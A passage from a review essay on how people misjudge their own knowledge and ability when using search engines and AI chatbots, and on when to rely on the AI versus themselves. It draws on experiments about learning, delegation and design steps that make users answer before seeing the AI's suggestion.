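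The second set of questions was about something else, so the higher ratings did not come simply from learning the answers. Reading the same explanations without searching for them did not have the same effect, yet ratings rose even when the search turned up nothing useful. To check whether participants were counting the internet as part of their ability, the researchers asked them to pick the brain scan that would match their own brain as they answered. Those who had searched picked scans showing more activity, which suggests that they thought the knowledge was in their heads.

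These experiments measured only what people believed. Mattes and Pieschl (2022) point out in *An Alignment of Standards Enhances Metacognitive Judgment Accuracy in Explanatory Knowledge Tasks* that without a test of performance, the experiments could not show that anyone had overestimated their ability.

Ward (2021), in *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own*, ran eight experiments with 1,917 people, who answered general-knowledge questions with or without Google. Those who used Google rated their own memory higher and predicted a higher score on a second test without Google. When they took that test, they did no better than people who had worked without Google from the start. Sanchez (2022) summarises each experiment in *People attribute information they found online to their own memory*.

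Ward then changed the conditions to find out what caused the error.

| What Ward changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| People wrote down their own answer before searching | They were less confident and predicted lower scores than ordinary Google users |
| Google's results took 25 seconds to appear | People were no more confident than those without Google |
| People without Google heard, falsely, that they had got 8 out of 10 right | Those who believed it were as confident in their memory as Google users |
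| The questions were easy | Google made no difference |
| People used a Wikipedia page instead of Google | They were better at remembering which answers had come from the internet |

The slow search supports the first explanation. It gave people the same information as a fast search but didn't raise their confidence, so a good result alone was not enough. Ward suggests that Google usually returns an answer before people have finished searching their own memory, so they never find out that they didn't know it.

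The false score supports the second explanation, because it raised confidence without supplying any information. But this support is limited, because Ward compared Google users only with the people who believed the score, and those people may already have had more faith in their memory.

Other studies suggest that the ease of searching contributes to the error. *Individual Inferences in Web-Based Information Environments* (Flanagin and Lew, 2023) discusses two of them. In Hamilton and Yao's experiment, people searched on their own phone or laptop, or on a laboratory device. Those who used their own device rated their cognitive abilities higher, presumably because searching felt smoother. In Stone and Storm's study, people who searched faster predicted higher scores on a later test of what they had looked up.

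People can also overrate their own ability after watching someone else perform a skill. In research described in Chicago Booth's *Easier seen than done*, Kardas and O'Brien found that the more people watched a skilled performance, the better they thought they could do it themselves, but their ability did not improve. An employee who has read 50 good emails from a chatbot may likewise feel that she could write one herself.

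The problem also occurs with outside help other than the internet. In *Harder Than You Think* (2021), Fisher and Oppenheimer studied outside help on a range of mental tasks, in eight experiments with 2,440 people. People judged themselves more accurately when the help came after a delay or when they had to choose to receive it.

### How well the effect replicates

Later work has supported the original result. *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) reports four experiments in which people who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain higher than people who read the same explanations without searching.

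Flanagin and Lew found an effect that depended on when people searched. In their first experiment, 178 people used the web to answer 15 trivia questions, then predicted what percentage they would get right on a similar quiz without a search engine.

| When people searched | Predicted unaided score |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 73.0% |
| After six seconds to think of an answer | 73.2% |
| After answering all 15 questions themselves | 62.2% |

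Nobody took the second quiz, so the experiment can't show which prediction was most accurate. But writing answers down lowered people's predictions by about 11 points, while a few seconds of thought made no difference. Perhaps people who only think of an answer can tell themselves afterwards that they would have got it right.

In the second experiment, all 266 participants first answered the questions themselves. Some then searched for the answers, others received the answers without searching, and the rest got no further information. The three groups' predictions for a future quiz were, in that order, 67.0%, 65.3% and 63.9%, and these differences could easily be due to chance. So searching did not clearly inflate people's predictions when they had first answered on their own.

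Searching still raised people's opinion of their memory, to 3.70 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.36 for those who got no further information. People who received the answers without searching showed no such increase. They even rated their own thinking lower (3.69, compared with 3.92), perhaps because they saw from the answers what they had got wrong. Whether searching appears to inflate self-assessment therefore depends on what people are asked, since it raised their ratings of their memory but had no clear effect on the scores they predicted.

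Mattes and Pieschl's own experiment is sometimes hard to tell apart from this research, but it tested how well people judge joint performance, in this case explanations that the internet helped them write. The 166 participants explained things like how tornadoes form, with and without the internet, and rated how confident they were that each explanation was good. On a seven-point scale, they overestimated the quality of their explanations by 0.55 points with the internet and 0.25 without it.

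The difference was also small and statistically significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.035; a two-sided test would have given about 0.07). When participants saw the scoring rules, their overestimation with the internet largely disappeared, although their explanations got no better. Some of the apparent overconfidence was therefore a disagreement about what counts as a good explanation.

### Learning less and failing to notice

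Relying on a chatbot during weeks of practice might change what someone can do alone, though a quick search for a trivia answer is unlikely to. People may become less able than they would have been, and they may also fail to notice. These are separate problems, since someone who knows she has forgotten how to do long division has lost a skill but still judges her ability accurately.

AI use changes people's bias in judging their unaided performance by

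change in estimated unaided score − change in actual unaided score

Suppose a student expects 60% on an exam and would get 60% if he practised alone. If he practises with a chatbot, still expects 60% and gets 50%, he overestimates himself by 10 points, although he is no more confident than before. He overestimates himself because he failed to notice that he learned less, not because he mistook the chatbot's ability for his own.

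*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known school experiment, which involved nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. In each session, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the students practised with or without AI, and then they took an exam without it. Some classes used an ordinary chat window running GPT-4. Others used a tutor based on the same model, instructed to give hints designed by teachers and not to give away the answer.

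Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than students who had only their books and notes, but 17% lower on the exam. Those with the tutor scored 127% higher in practice and about the same on the exam. Yet students who had used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less or done worse on the exam. Those who had used the tutor thought it had improved their exam performance, although it had not.

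Students in the first group therefore did not realize that the AI had harmed their unaided performance, while those in the second believed it had helped, though the exam showed no benefit. Only the second group's misjudgment fits the idea that people take credit for the AI's help. These students may have been optimistic because they inferred their ability from their impressive practice scores. It is less clear why the much smaller rise in practice scores with the ordinary chatbot did not make students optimistic too.

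Adults seem to have noticed more in an experiment by Anthropic. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, the AI users averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI users had finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but the difference could have been due to chance.

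The engineers without AI also reported learning more, and some AI users said they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. So those who learned less seem to have had some idea of it, though this does not prove that their judgement was accurate. To measure bias, Shen and Tamkin would have had to ask the engineers how many questions they thought they had got right.

The results of these experiments differ in which of the two quantities changed.

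| Help | Actual unaided performance | What people thought of themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Google, in Ward's experiments | No better | Higher |
| Ordinary chatbot, in Bastani and colleagues' | Lower | About the same |
| Tutor, in Bastani and colleagues' | About the same | Higher |
| Coding assistant, in Shen and Tamkin's | Lower | Lower |

Neither experiment with AI measured the loss of a skill. The students and engineers were learning something new, so the lower scores show that they learned less than they could have. To show a loss, researchers would have to test people on something they could already do, let them rely on AI for a while, and test them again without it. To show that people had not noticed the loss, researchers would also have to ask them before each test how well they expected to do.

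### The Deep3 study

*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, April 2026) reports what looks like a clear case of people failing to notice how little they had learned. The researchers built Deep3, a chatbot that can make users do more of the thinking, and tested it on 85 people, mostly university students. Each participant used one of four versions to learn an academic concept and to solve a logic puzzle about weighing coins.

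A standard version of the AI answered questions directly. Another asked users to explain its answers in their own words, then corrected their explanations. A third raised counterarguments and common misconceptions. The last gave step-by-step guidance and held back the solution. After each task, participants rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered an open question, which a researcher graded.

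Users of the standard chatbot rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5 on average but earned an average grade of 1.90 out of 3. Users who had to explain the answers back rated their understanding at 4.32 and earned 2.36. When both scales are converted to 0–100, the standard group's rating exceeded its grade by 28 points (91 versus 63), and the other group's by 4 (83 versus 79).

This calculation is only a rough guide, because the ratings were not predicted grades. About two thirds of the difference between the gaps comes from the grades rather than the ratings, so explaining answers back may have brought ratings and grades closer mainly by helping people learn.

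Even that is uncertain, because the four groups' grades on the concept did not differ significantly, and the researchers do not clearly test whether the ratings differed. The evidence on learning is stronger for the puzzle, where users of the standard chatbot averaged 1.40 out of 4 and those with step-by-step guidance did significantly better. However, Eleftheriou and colleagues' discussion compares the standard group's rating of 4.65 for the concept with its grade of 1.40 for the puzzle, which makes the group look more overconfident than it was on either task.

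The standard chatbot also gave longer answers and lacked the other versions' summaries and quizzes, so conversation style may not explain all the differences. The study can suggest that some chatbots leave people with a more accurate view of their understanding than others do. Because no group worked without AI, it can't show that chatbots make people overconfident. Students who read a textbook chapter for eight minutes might also have rated their understanding at 4.65.

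### When people credit the tool

Several experiments found no sign that people mistake the AI's ability for their own. In the first law-school experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, ChatGPT users estimated that they would have got 11.6 questions right alone. In the second, people who had worked alone thought they had got 13.6 right. The comparison is loose because the two groups came from different experiments, but if the ChatGPT users had counted ChatGPT's work as their own, their estimate should have been the higher of the two.

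In *Designing Against Deskilling* and *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, people underestimated their scores on a later test whether or not they had used AI. In Colombatto and colleagues' planning study, people who had received AI advice were no more confident in themselves than others when they later planned an event alone.

Ren and Cho (2026), in *Delegating Before Learning*, suggest why this might happen. They interviewed twelve students about their messages at university and have so far analysed six of the interviews in depth. The students used AI for 62 of the 80 kinds of correspondence they had with teaching and administrative staff, but for only 6 of the 30 with other students. A common reason for using it was that they doubted their own writing.

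Ren and Cho argue that a friendly reply to an email makes a student a little surer of her writing if she wrote the email herself, but if a chatbot wrote it, the reply makes her surer of the chatbot instead. She may then delegate the next email too, get no practice, and go on doubting herself. On this account, heavy users would not overrate their unaided ability and might underrate it, at least until lack of practice justified their doubts.

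Ren and Cho present this as a hypothesis drawn from a few interviews. They predict that heavy users will still recognise a good email but become less able to write one. Kardas and O'Brien found that seeing good performances made people think they could do as well themselves, which suggests that heavy users could come to overrate their own ability. To test this, researchers could ask regular users to predict how well they will write an email without the AI, and then have them write it.

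### What separates the two sets of results

Results seem to depend heavily on whether people have a chance to notice what they don't know before they get help. Ward's participants lost their extra confidence when they had to write an answer before searching or wait 25 seconds for the results. Flanagin and Lew's participants made lower predictions after answering the quiz themselves.

Fisher and Oppenheimer found that choosing to receive help made people's self-assessment more accurate, but in other experiments, people who actively searched for an answer rated themselves higher than people who simply received it. These findings seem to conflict, but the reason for seeking help may explain the difference. Someone who asks for help after getting stuck learns that she needed it, whereas someone who searches because the experimenter told her to does not learn this and may feel that she found the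 answer herself.

AI tools could make users either more or less likely than web search does to mistake outside knowledge for their own. A chatbot user has to type a request and read a reply, which should make the source of the answer more obvious than when a search result appears at once. A model that reasons for half a minute also gives her time to notice that she can't answer the question herself. But an assistant that completes her sentence or code before she has thought about it removes even the short pause of a web search. Researchers have not compared these kinds of AI help in the way Ward compared fast and slow searches.

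Feedback helps people judge their own ability only if it is about their own performance. In Li and colleagues' experiment, immediate feedback on each answer weakened participants' tendency to keep matching the AI's level of confidence after the AI was gone. By contrast, the director's praise for the rent report reflects the employee's joint performance with the AI. If she takes it as evidence of her own ability, more praise will make her self-assessment less accurate. High practice scores could have misled the students who used the mathematics tutor in the same way.

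How people judge their own ability also depends on the wording of the question. Fernandes and colleagues asked participants for separate scores for themselves, ChatGPT and the two together, which reminded them that these could differ. A general question, such as whether someone has a good memory or understands a topic, doesn't remind them of this. In Flanagin and Lew's second experiment, the same people rated their memory higher after searching but did not clearly expect a higher score without searching.

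Careful wording does not always prevent the error, though. In the first experiment, the question explicitly ruled out using a search engine, yet people who had searched immediately still predicted a higher score than those who had first answered for themselves. The wording can affect whether an error shows up, but it doesn't seem to cause all of it.

How people use a chatbot may affect what they learn. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, engineers who had the assistant write or debug most of the code averaged below 40% on the quiz. Those who asked conceptual questions, or asked for explanations of the code it wrote, averaged 65% or more. Only a few people followed each pattern of use, and they chose it themselves, so those who scored higher may have been more interested in learning.

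Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026), in *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, analysed 500 chatbot conversations from four university courses and found that students mainly used the chatbots to get answers. When a chatbot was optional, use was concentrated around exams, with 59% of a semester's interactions in a single week. When AI was part of the coursework, students often pasted in the assignment questions word for word.

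However, copying an answer does not necessarily make people misjudge their own ability more. A student who pastes in a question and copies the reply has little reason to think she could have solved it herself. Someone who asks for an explanation will probably learn more, but she may also feel more strongly that she understands. Researchers first found the search-engine effect among people looking up explanations, and Eliseev and Marsh replicated that finding. The employee would have to close the chat window and explain the rent index to a colleague to find out how much of the explanation she has retained.

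## Deciding when to rely on the AI and when on oneself

Suppose a tenant asks the charity employee whether his landlord gave enough notice of a rent rise. She thinks so, but the chatbot's answer is no. If all she wants is the right answer, she should go with whichever is more likely to be right on this question. To do that, she has to know how likely she is to be right about this case, and she can't learn that from her general record on tenancy questions.

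Suppose someone answering tenants' questions gets 90% right in one half and 30% right in the other, while the chatbot gets 75% right in both.

| What she does | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Answers everything herself | 60% |
| Hands a random half to the chatbot | 67.5% |
| Hands everything to the chatbot | 75% |
| Hands over only the half she is bad at | 82.5% |

The last row assumes that she always knows which half a question belongs to. If she sorts only a share *s* of each half correctly, her score in percent is 52.5 + 30*s*, so she has to sort more than three quarters of the questions correctly to do better than by handing them all over. Keeping a question she is bad at lowers the chance of a right answer by 45 points, while handing over one she is good at lowers it by only 15, so she should hand over a question when she is in doubt.

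Sensitivity, or how well a user's confidence separates her right answers from her wrong ones, matters more here than her average confidence. Suppose two users are each 90% accurate on half the questions and 30% accurate on the other half, while a chatbot is 75% accurate on both. The first user is 60% confident in every answer. She has no bias on average, but she can't tell the halves apart, so the best she can do is give every question to the chatbot and score 75%. The second is 99% confident in her stronger half and 65% confident in her weaker half. She overestimates herself by 22 points on average but still scores 82.5%, because she gives the chatbot only the questions in her weaker half. Her bias would lower her score if it raised her confidence in that half above 75%. At 80%, for example, she would keep every question and score 60%.

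Users often see the AI's answer before deciding whether to rely on it, and then their decision matters only when they disagree with it. If the question is yes-or-no and their errors are independent of the AI's, whichever of the two is more accurate on such questions is still more likely to be right. For example, if an employee is right 90% of the time and the chatbot 75%, she will be right in three out of four disagreements.

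### Delegation before chatbots

The classic 2018 experiment on this choice had 449 people label 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, with ten possible labels for each. The AI was an image classifier among the best of its time. *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019) describes the experiment in a working paper that became a journal article in 2022.

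The AI alone got 77% of the images right, and people alone got 71.7%. Another group of people knew the AI's accuracy and could hand it any image without seeing its answer. They got 74.0%, which was not significantly better than working alone and was worse than the 77% they would have got by handing over every image.

The researchers then simulated reversing the roles, using answers from participants who had labelled all 100 images. The AI kept an image if its estimated chance of being right was at least 71.7%, people's average accuracy, and otherwise passed it to a person. These pairs labelled 87.0% of images correctly, close to the 89.9% they could have reached if every image that either partner labelled correctly had gone to that partner. People might have done better or worse if they had seen only the difficult images the AI passed on.

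In a second experiment, 453 people also rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. One group freely chose which images to delegate to the AI. The researchers advised a second group to delegate every image rated below 4, and in a third group this happened automatically. The first group delegated 13% of images and the other two about 34%, so people were willing to use the AI. But accuracy was only slightly higher with the advice (76.7%) and the automatic rule (77.5%) than with free delegation (74.8%).

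Fügener and colleagues blame poor self-knowledge. Among the 41 images that fewer than 70% of people could label, certainty had no clear relation to how hard an image was. This failure was limited, because overall, people were right more often when they were more certain. When people in the first group labelled an image themselves, they were right 43% of the time at a certainty of 1 and 87% at a certainty of 4.

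The AI may also have been less accurate on the images people handed over. If people in the automatic group were right on 87% of the images they kept, the AI would have been right on only about 59% of those it received, far below its average of 77%. This is a rough estimate, because the 87% comes from a different group. But it suggests that self-knowledge would have helped less here than in the tenancy example, where the chatbot is equally good at both halves.

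Feedback did not help either. In a later experiment with 289 people, one group learned the right answer and the AI's answer after each image. They delegated about as often as the others (12%) and were no more accurate.

A chatbot could in principle hand questions back to the user in the same way, by using the hidden probabilities that Steyvers and colleagues studied.

### Do people who overrate themselves use AI too little?

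The tenancy example predicts that they will. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, tested this with 249 people and two sets of six logic questions. Participants answered each question, saw advice that was right on four questions in each set, and could then change their answer. After each set they estimated how many they had got right. These are the results for the first set:

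| Estimate of the score | Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 50% | 72% |
| Accurate | 53% | 61% |
| Too high | 32% | 45% |

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju conclude that people who overestimate themselves rely too little on AI. But participants estimated their score after receiving the advice, so they were judging their result with the AI's help rather than their own ability. The study also used the same six answers to identify overestimators and to measure how well each group did. Participants who rejected good advice scored lower, and if they gave the same estimate as everyone else, the lower score put them among the overestimators. Rejecting advice may therefore have caused the overestimation rather than resulted from it.

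Some participants then took a four-question tutorial that showed them their mistakes and explained the right answers. Among the 87 who had misjudged their first score, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. Those who had overestimated themselves scored slightly higher on the second set (51%, up from 46%), but the rise was not statistically significant. The scores of those who had underestimated themselves fell from 73% to 55%.

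The researchers suggest that the tutorial made the second group feel superior to the AI. Regression to the mean probably explains part of both changes, because the researchers used the first scores both to form the groups and to measure the changes. Across all participants, the tutorial made no significant difference to the second score.

In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) changed people's self-confidence instead of only measuring it. In a preliminary experiment, 241 people predicted, without AI, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Thinking of reasons why their answer might be wrong improved people's calibration, as did practice with feedback on their accuracy and confidence, but betting on their answers did not. The group that got no such help was the worst calibrated, yet its members were more satisfied that their confidence was appropriate than people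 in the two groups that improved.

The main experiment gave 117 people an AI that was right on 75% of the cases and displayed its confidence. About half had first practised on 20 cases with feedback. When people in this group disagreed with the AI, they chose the answer held with more confidence, their own or the AI's, more often than the others did, much as the rule recommends. They made fewer errors than the others on cases where the AI was right, but no fewer where it was wrong. Only this group's final accuracy was above the AI's 75%.

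Practice seems to have helped mainly by making people better at predicting incomes, rather than at deciding when to rely on the AI. The group that practised was already right 78% of the time before seeing the AI's answers, and its final answers were not significantly better. When participants disagreed with the AI, this group was no more accurate than the other. Relying on whichever was more confident, the person or the AI, also led to errors when the AI's confidence was misleading, and the group that practised made more errors in those cases than the other group.

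### Two ways of overrating that lead to opposite mistakes

Overrating oneself can cause under-reliance on the AI, while overrating the joint result can cause over-reliance, because people use the two judgements for different decisions. The same person could easily make both mistakes in one day. When the employee disagrees with the chatbot about the notice period, she weighs her own chance of being right against the chatbot's. If she overrates her own, she will overrule some of its right answers. Once the rent report is finished, she decides whether to check it further. If she overrates the report, she will stop too soon and leave the chatbot's errors in.

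People who overrate themselves also don't under-rely on the AI if they overrate it even more, as ChatGPT users did in the first law-school experiment. They estimated, somewhat unreliably, that ChatGPT was about six questions ahead of them, when it was really about four ahead. Most of them relied on it heavily.

In Colombatto and colleagues' first planning study, people were more likely to ask for AI advice when they had less confidence in themselves and more in the AI. This is consistent with people comparing the two, but it doesn't show that their confidence was justified.

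### Estate agents and loan predictions

More recent experiments tested professionals. In *Knowing (Not) to Know* (2025), von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues asked 149 German estate agents to predict the asking prices of four flats, with €50 prizes for the ten most accurate. Predictions within 10% of the asking price qualified as correct. For each flat, agents chose whether their own prediction or the AI's would count, without seeing what the AI had predicted. Half of them had first studied charts of how the AI weighed features such as floor space and year of construction.

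| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy agents expected of themselves | 54.2% | 43.7% |
| Their actual accuracy | 10.8% | 14.4% |
| Flats handed to the AI | 41% | 54% |
| Average error of the final predictions | €335,426 | €183,929 |

The explanation made the agents less overconfident, and they delegated more often and more effectively. It did not significantly improve their own pricing or raise the accuracy they expected of the AI. They still priced far too many flats themselves. The AI's average error was €113,524, so they would have done better to delegate every flat. A perfect division of the flats between the agents and the AI would have reduced the average error to €92,450.

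Agents without the explanation expected the AI to be right about 64% of the time, ten points more often than themselves, yet they assessed most of the flats themselves. They may have thought they knew these particular flats better than average. Von Zahn and colleagues propose that people delegate when they feel unable to do a task, rather than when they think the AI would do it better. If so, an expert who feels competent will do the work herself even if she knows the AI is more accurate.

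The second experiment tested whether explanations also help people tell one case from another. For each of 30 loans, finance and insurance workers judged whether the borrower had repaid it and rated their confidence. The researchers recruited 200 people and kept 152 after excluding those who were inattentive. An earlier group had judged 80.5% of the easier loans and 46.2% of the harder ones correctly.

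Without the explanation, average confidence was 69.8% on the easier loans and 67.5% on the harder ones. With it, confidence fell to 66.2% and 61.0%. The gap in confidence between the two grew from 2.3 to 5.2 points, though the gap in accuracy was 34 points. Sensitivity improved a little, but most of the change was a general loss of confidence. Workers with the explanation handed 59.1% of the loans to the AI, compared with 53.5% for those without the explanation, and 66.0% of the final predictions were right, up from 63.2%.

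A general loss of confidence is useful when people are overconfident and the AI is good. With a poor AI, it could lead people to hand over work they do better themselves. Even here, the explanation made people more underconfident about the loans they were good at judging. The explanation lowered confidence mainly among those who thought the AI's reasoning differed from their own.

### How often the pair beats the better partner

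Few of these groups beat the AI they worked with, and the wider literature shows the same pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, human-AI pairs did worse than the better of the two partners working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39), though a pair may still beat the person alone.

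The average combines gains by pairs in which the person was better than the AI with losses by pairs in which the AI was better. This is partly because people start from their own answers. Someone who is better than the AI loses nothing by keeping hers, and she can gain by taking the AI's advice just in the cases where it is clearly useful. Someone who is worse than the AI has to give up her own answers to avoid a loss, which the estate agents were reluctant to do.

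The type of task also mattered. According to the summary in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), human-AI pairs did worse than the better partner alone on decisions, such as detecting fake reviews or making diagnoses, but did relatively well when creating content such as text and images. In creative work, the person and the AI can contribute different parts, whereas a decision often requires choosing between two answers.

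Newer studies have not changed the overall result. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) used AI agents to search for, read and combine experiments, with very little human involvement. In experiments that also tested the AI alone, human-AI pairs did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better partner alone (95% interval 0.18 to 0.52). This interval overlaps with that of the earlier analysis, so the result doesn't show that the gap is growing. It may grow as models improve, though, because more experiments will pair people with an AI that is better than they are.

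*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion from a re-analysis of the 74 studies behind the 2024 results. It suggests that human–AI pairs could do better if people received both feedback on outcomes and explanations from the AI, which would help them learn. The studies it compared also differed in many other ways, and the paper calls for direct experiments.

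### The case for deferring

If pairs lose accuracy mainly when the AI is better, the obvious remedy is for the person to defer. The employee wants the right answer, and the chatbot is right more often than she is on questions of this kind. Unless she has a reliable sign that this question is an exception, she should accept its answer, even though she knows some of the answers she accepts will be wrong.

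A better chatbot makes this argument much stronger. Suppose it gets 95% of tenancy questions right in both halves, while the employee still gets 90% of one half right and 30% of the other. If she hands everything over, she scores 95%. If she keeps the half she is good at, which was the best strategy before, she scores 92.5%. Even with perfect self-knowledge, she would now do best to hand everything over, so she does just as well by deferring without any self-knowledge.

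Ma and colleagues measure over-reliance as how often a person's final answer is wrong when the AI's answer is wrong. By that measure, someone who always follows a chatbot that is right 95% of the time gets the worst possible score, even though following it may be the best choice. The high follow rates in Shaw and Nave's experiments likewise show poor judgement only if participants had some way to tell that the chatbot was often wrong.

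The argument holds only if the user knows roughly how accurate the AI is. If the employee believes the chatbot is right 95% of the time but it is right only 50% of the time, deferring to it lowers her score from 60% to 50%. The law-school participants, who greatly overrated ChatGPT, had a poor basis for deciding how much to defer to it.

### When the AI's errors are uneven

Few AI systems are equally good at everything. A chatbot that is right 95% of the time might be right only half the time on the 10% of questions that concern a recent change in the law, and always right on the rest. If an employee who is right 90% of the time on both kinds of question answers that 10% herself and leaves the rest to the chatbot, together they get 99% right.

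She doesn't have to identify those questions perfectly. Taking over one of them raises the chance of a right answer by 40 percentage points, and taking over any other question lowers it by 10, so she improves her expected score as long as more than one in five of the questions she takes over concern the new law. But she now has to know where the chatbot is weak as well as where she is strong. If she gets only 30% of the questions about the new law right, she should still follow the chatbot or find a third source.

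The older experiments suggest that this kind of gain is possible. The best possible division of the photographs between people and the AI would have scored 13 points more than the AI alone, and the best division of the flats would have cut the AI's average error by about a fifth. In both cases, though, people's actual choices led to much worse results than the AI achieved alone.

A user can also check an answer instead of replacing it. If the employee checks every answer from a chatbot that is right 95% of the time and corrects 60% of its errors, her score rises by 3 points. She loses that gain if she also changes slightly more than 3% of its right answers to wrong ones. The rarer the errors, the more careful a checker has to be about rejecting right answers. The employee will usually do better by looking up the notice period in the legislation than by relying on her own hunch again.

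### Goals, responsibility and practice

Users care about more than accuracy. When the employee writes to her director about the late report, the email should reflect how much she wants to admit and what she wants him to approve. A chatbot can't make those choices better than she can, because she decides what counts as a good result. Once she has explained them, it may well word the email better than she would.

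Kim and colleagues found that the AI often makes some of these choices too. A user who accepts a draft for its prose may also accept decisions she would rather have made herself.

When an employee uses a chatbot to advise a tenant, the tenant will blame her, not the chatbot, if he loses money because of bad advice. Her responsibility to him is mainly to get the answer right, and she is more likely to get it wrong if she overrules a more accurate source. Her responsibility is therefore not a good reason to decide for herself, though some people argue that whoever is responsible for a decision should make it. It is a reason to find out how reliable the chatbot is, to understand the answer well enough to explain it, and to check more carefully when a mistake would be expensive. People may also have a right to a human decision in some matters, such as whether to evict someone, but that right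 doesn't depend on people being more accurate.

The case for deferring is also made one question at a time, and leaves out how deferring affects the user over time. The high-school students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did worse on the exam, which they took without it. An employee who always accepts the chatbot's answers may never learn enough to spot its mistakes about the new law, and she gets no evidence of how accurate she would be on her own.

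This is a good reason for the employee to practise, but it doesn't justify overruling a better answer. She could write down her own answer first, then look at the chatbot's and use whichever is likelier to be right. That takes longer but doesn't reduce accuracy, and AI seems to save people less time on very short tasks than they expect anyway. If she instead handled a random tenth of tenants' questions entirely alone, her score would fall from 95% to 91.5% with the chatbot that is right 95% of the time in both halves.

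The value of practice depends on whether the employee will need the skill. Someone who only passes on routine answers may have little use for it. This employee has more use for it because the director wants her to answer questions at a training day without the chatbot.

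## What helps users judge their contribution

If the charity employee writes down her own answer before she looks at the chatbot's, she gets some practice and can find out how often she is right. Researchers have tried building steps like this into AI tools, for users to take before, during and after the work.

A step that helps in one way may fail in another. It might lead the employee to accept fewer of the chatbot's mistakes (reliance), or to send tenants more correct answers (accuracy). It might help her know more at the training day (learning), or predict more accurately how well she will do there (self-knowledge). Most experiments have measured reliance or accuracy, and few have measured self-knowledge.

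### Before the AI answers

Tankelevitch and colleagues propose that AI tools should help people plan before they write a prompt. If a user requests a rent report, the tool could first ask who will read it and what it should persuade them to do. It could also warn that a vague request is unlikely to work, before the user sends it. In one study they discuss, participants split a task into steps and passed the AI's output from each step to the next. They said this helped them think the task through.

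A plan might also help people judge their contribution. If the employee writes down her aims before she opens the chatbot, she can see afterwards which decisions she brought to the report. This benefit is only plausible, because the studies of planning tools covered prompting, not how people divided the credit.

The evidence is better on making people think before they see the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three "cognitive forcing functions", design features that interrupt quick acceptance. One made people answer before seeing the AI's suggestion and then let them revise. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button.

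The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. For comparison, some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and others had no AI. These are the results for picking the ingredient:

| | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall |
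|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 56% |
| Suggestion after a forcing step | 27% | 57% |

The forcing steps cut the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%. The experiment detected no difference in effectiveness between answering first, waiting and clicking. But overall accuracy rose by only 1 point, which implies that people did worse when the AI was right. A quarter of the suggestions were wrong, so the 19-point gain in accuracy on those should have raised overall accuracy by almost 5 points. Accuracy on the rest must therefore have fallen by about 5 points.

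Given those effects, forcing steps raise accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 79% of the time. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, they would lower accuracy by almost 4 points. This is a rough calculation from group averages, and people might treat a better AI differently. Still, a step that makes people more sceptical of every suggestion helps less as the suggestions improve.

Answering first may improve users' self-knowledge more than their accuracy. In the search-engine experiments, people who wrote down their answers before searching were less confident that they would do well without the search engine. Buçinca and colleagues didn't ask participants how well they would do alone.

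### Doubts, hints and questions from the AI

Answering a question before seeing AI advice does not by itself protect people from bad advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), Bo, Wan and Anderson asked 400 people to answer two law-school admission questions and estimate the number of objects in two pictures. Everyone answered, saw advice from GPT-4o, then answered again. The researchers chose the advice on the law-school questions so that half of it was wrong.

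One group got plain advice, and another got the same advice with a reminder to verify it. A third group saw the advice with words the model had been uncertain about highlighted. A fourth got the explanation without the answer, which they had to work out themselves. The table covers law-school questions on which people initially disagreed with the advice.

| Advice | Adopted it when it was right | Rejected it when it was wrong |
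|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| With the answer only implied | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting and implied answers made people significantly better at rejecting wrong advice. They also seem to have made people reject more right advice, although this could be due to chance. Only the reminder improved the balance between rejecting wrong advice and accepting right advice, and it did not do so in the counting task. None of the changes significantly improved people's final accuracy in either task.

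Bo and colleagues also measured one kind of self-knowledge by asking people how confident they were before and after the advice. On the law-school questions, confidence rose more when people made the wrong decision about the advice than when they made the right one. The reminder helped a little, since among people who saw it and followed the advice, confidence rose less when the advice was wrong. But each person answered only two of these questions, and the researchers warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder that never changes.

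The results of Steyvers and colleagues suggest that a model's statements of doubt help users only if they reflect its actual uncertainty. Highlighting single words may be a poor way to convey this uncertainty, because a model can be uncertain about which of two synonyms to use even when it is quite certain of the answer.

AI tools can also ask the user questions. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested this with 214 people and five workplace writing tasks. For each task, participants saw the AI's plan and draft, then judged whether the draft was ready to use. The researchers had planted errors in three of the five tasks.

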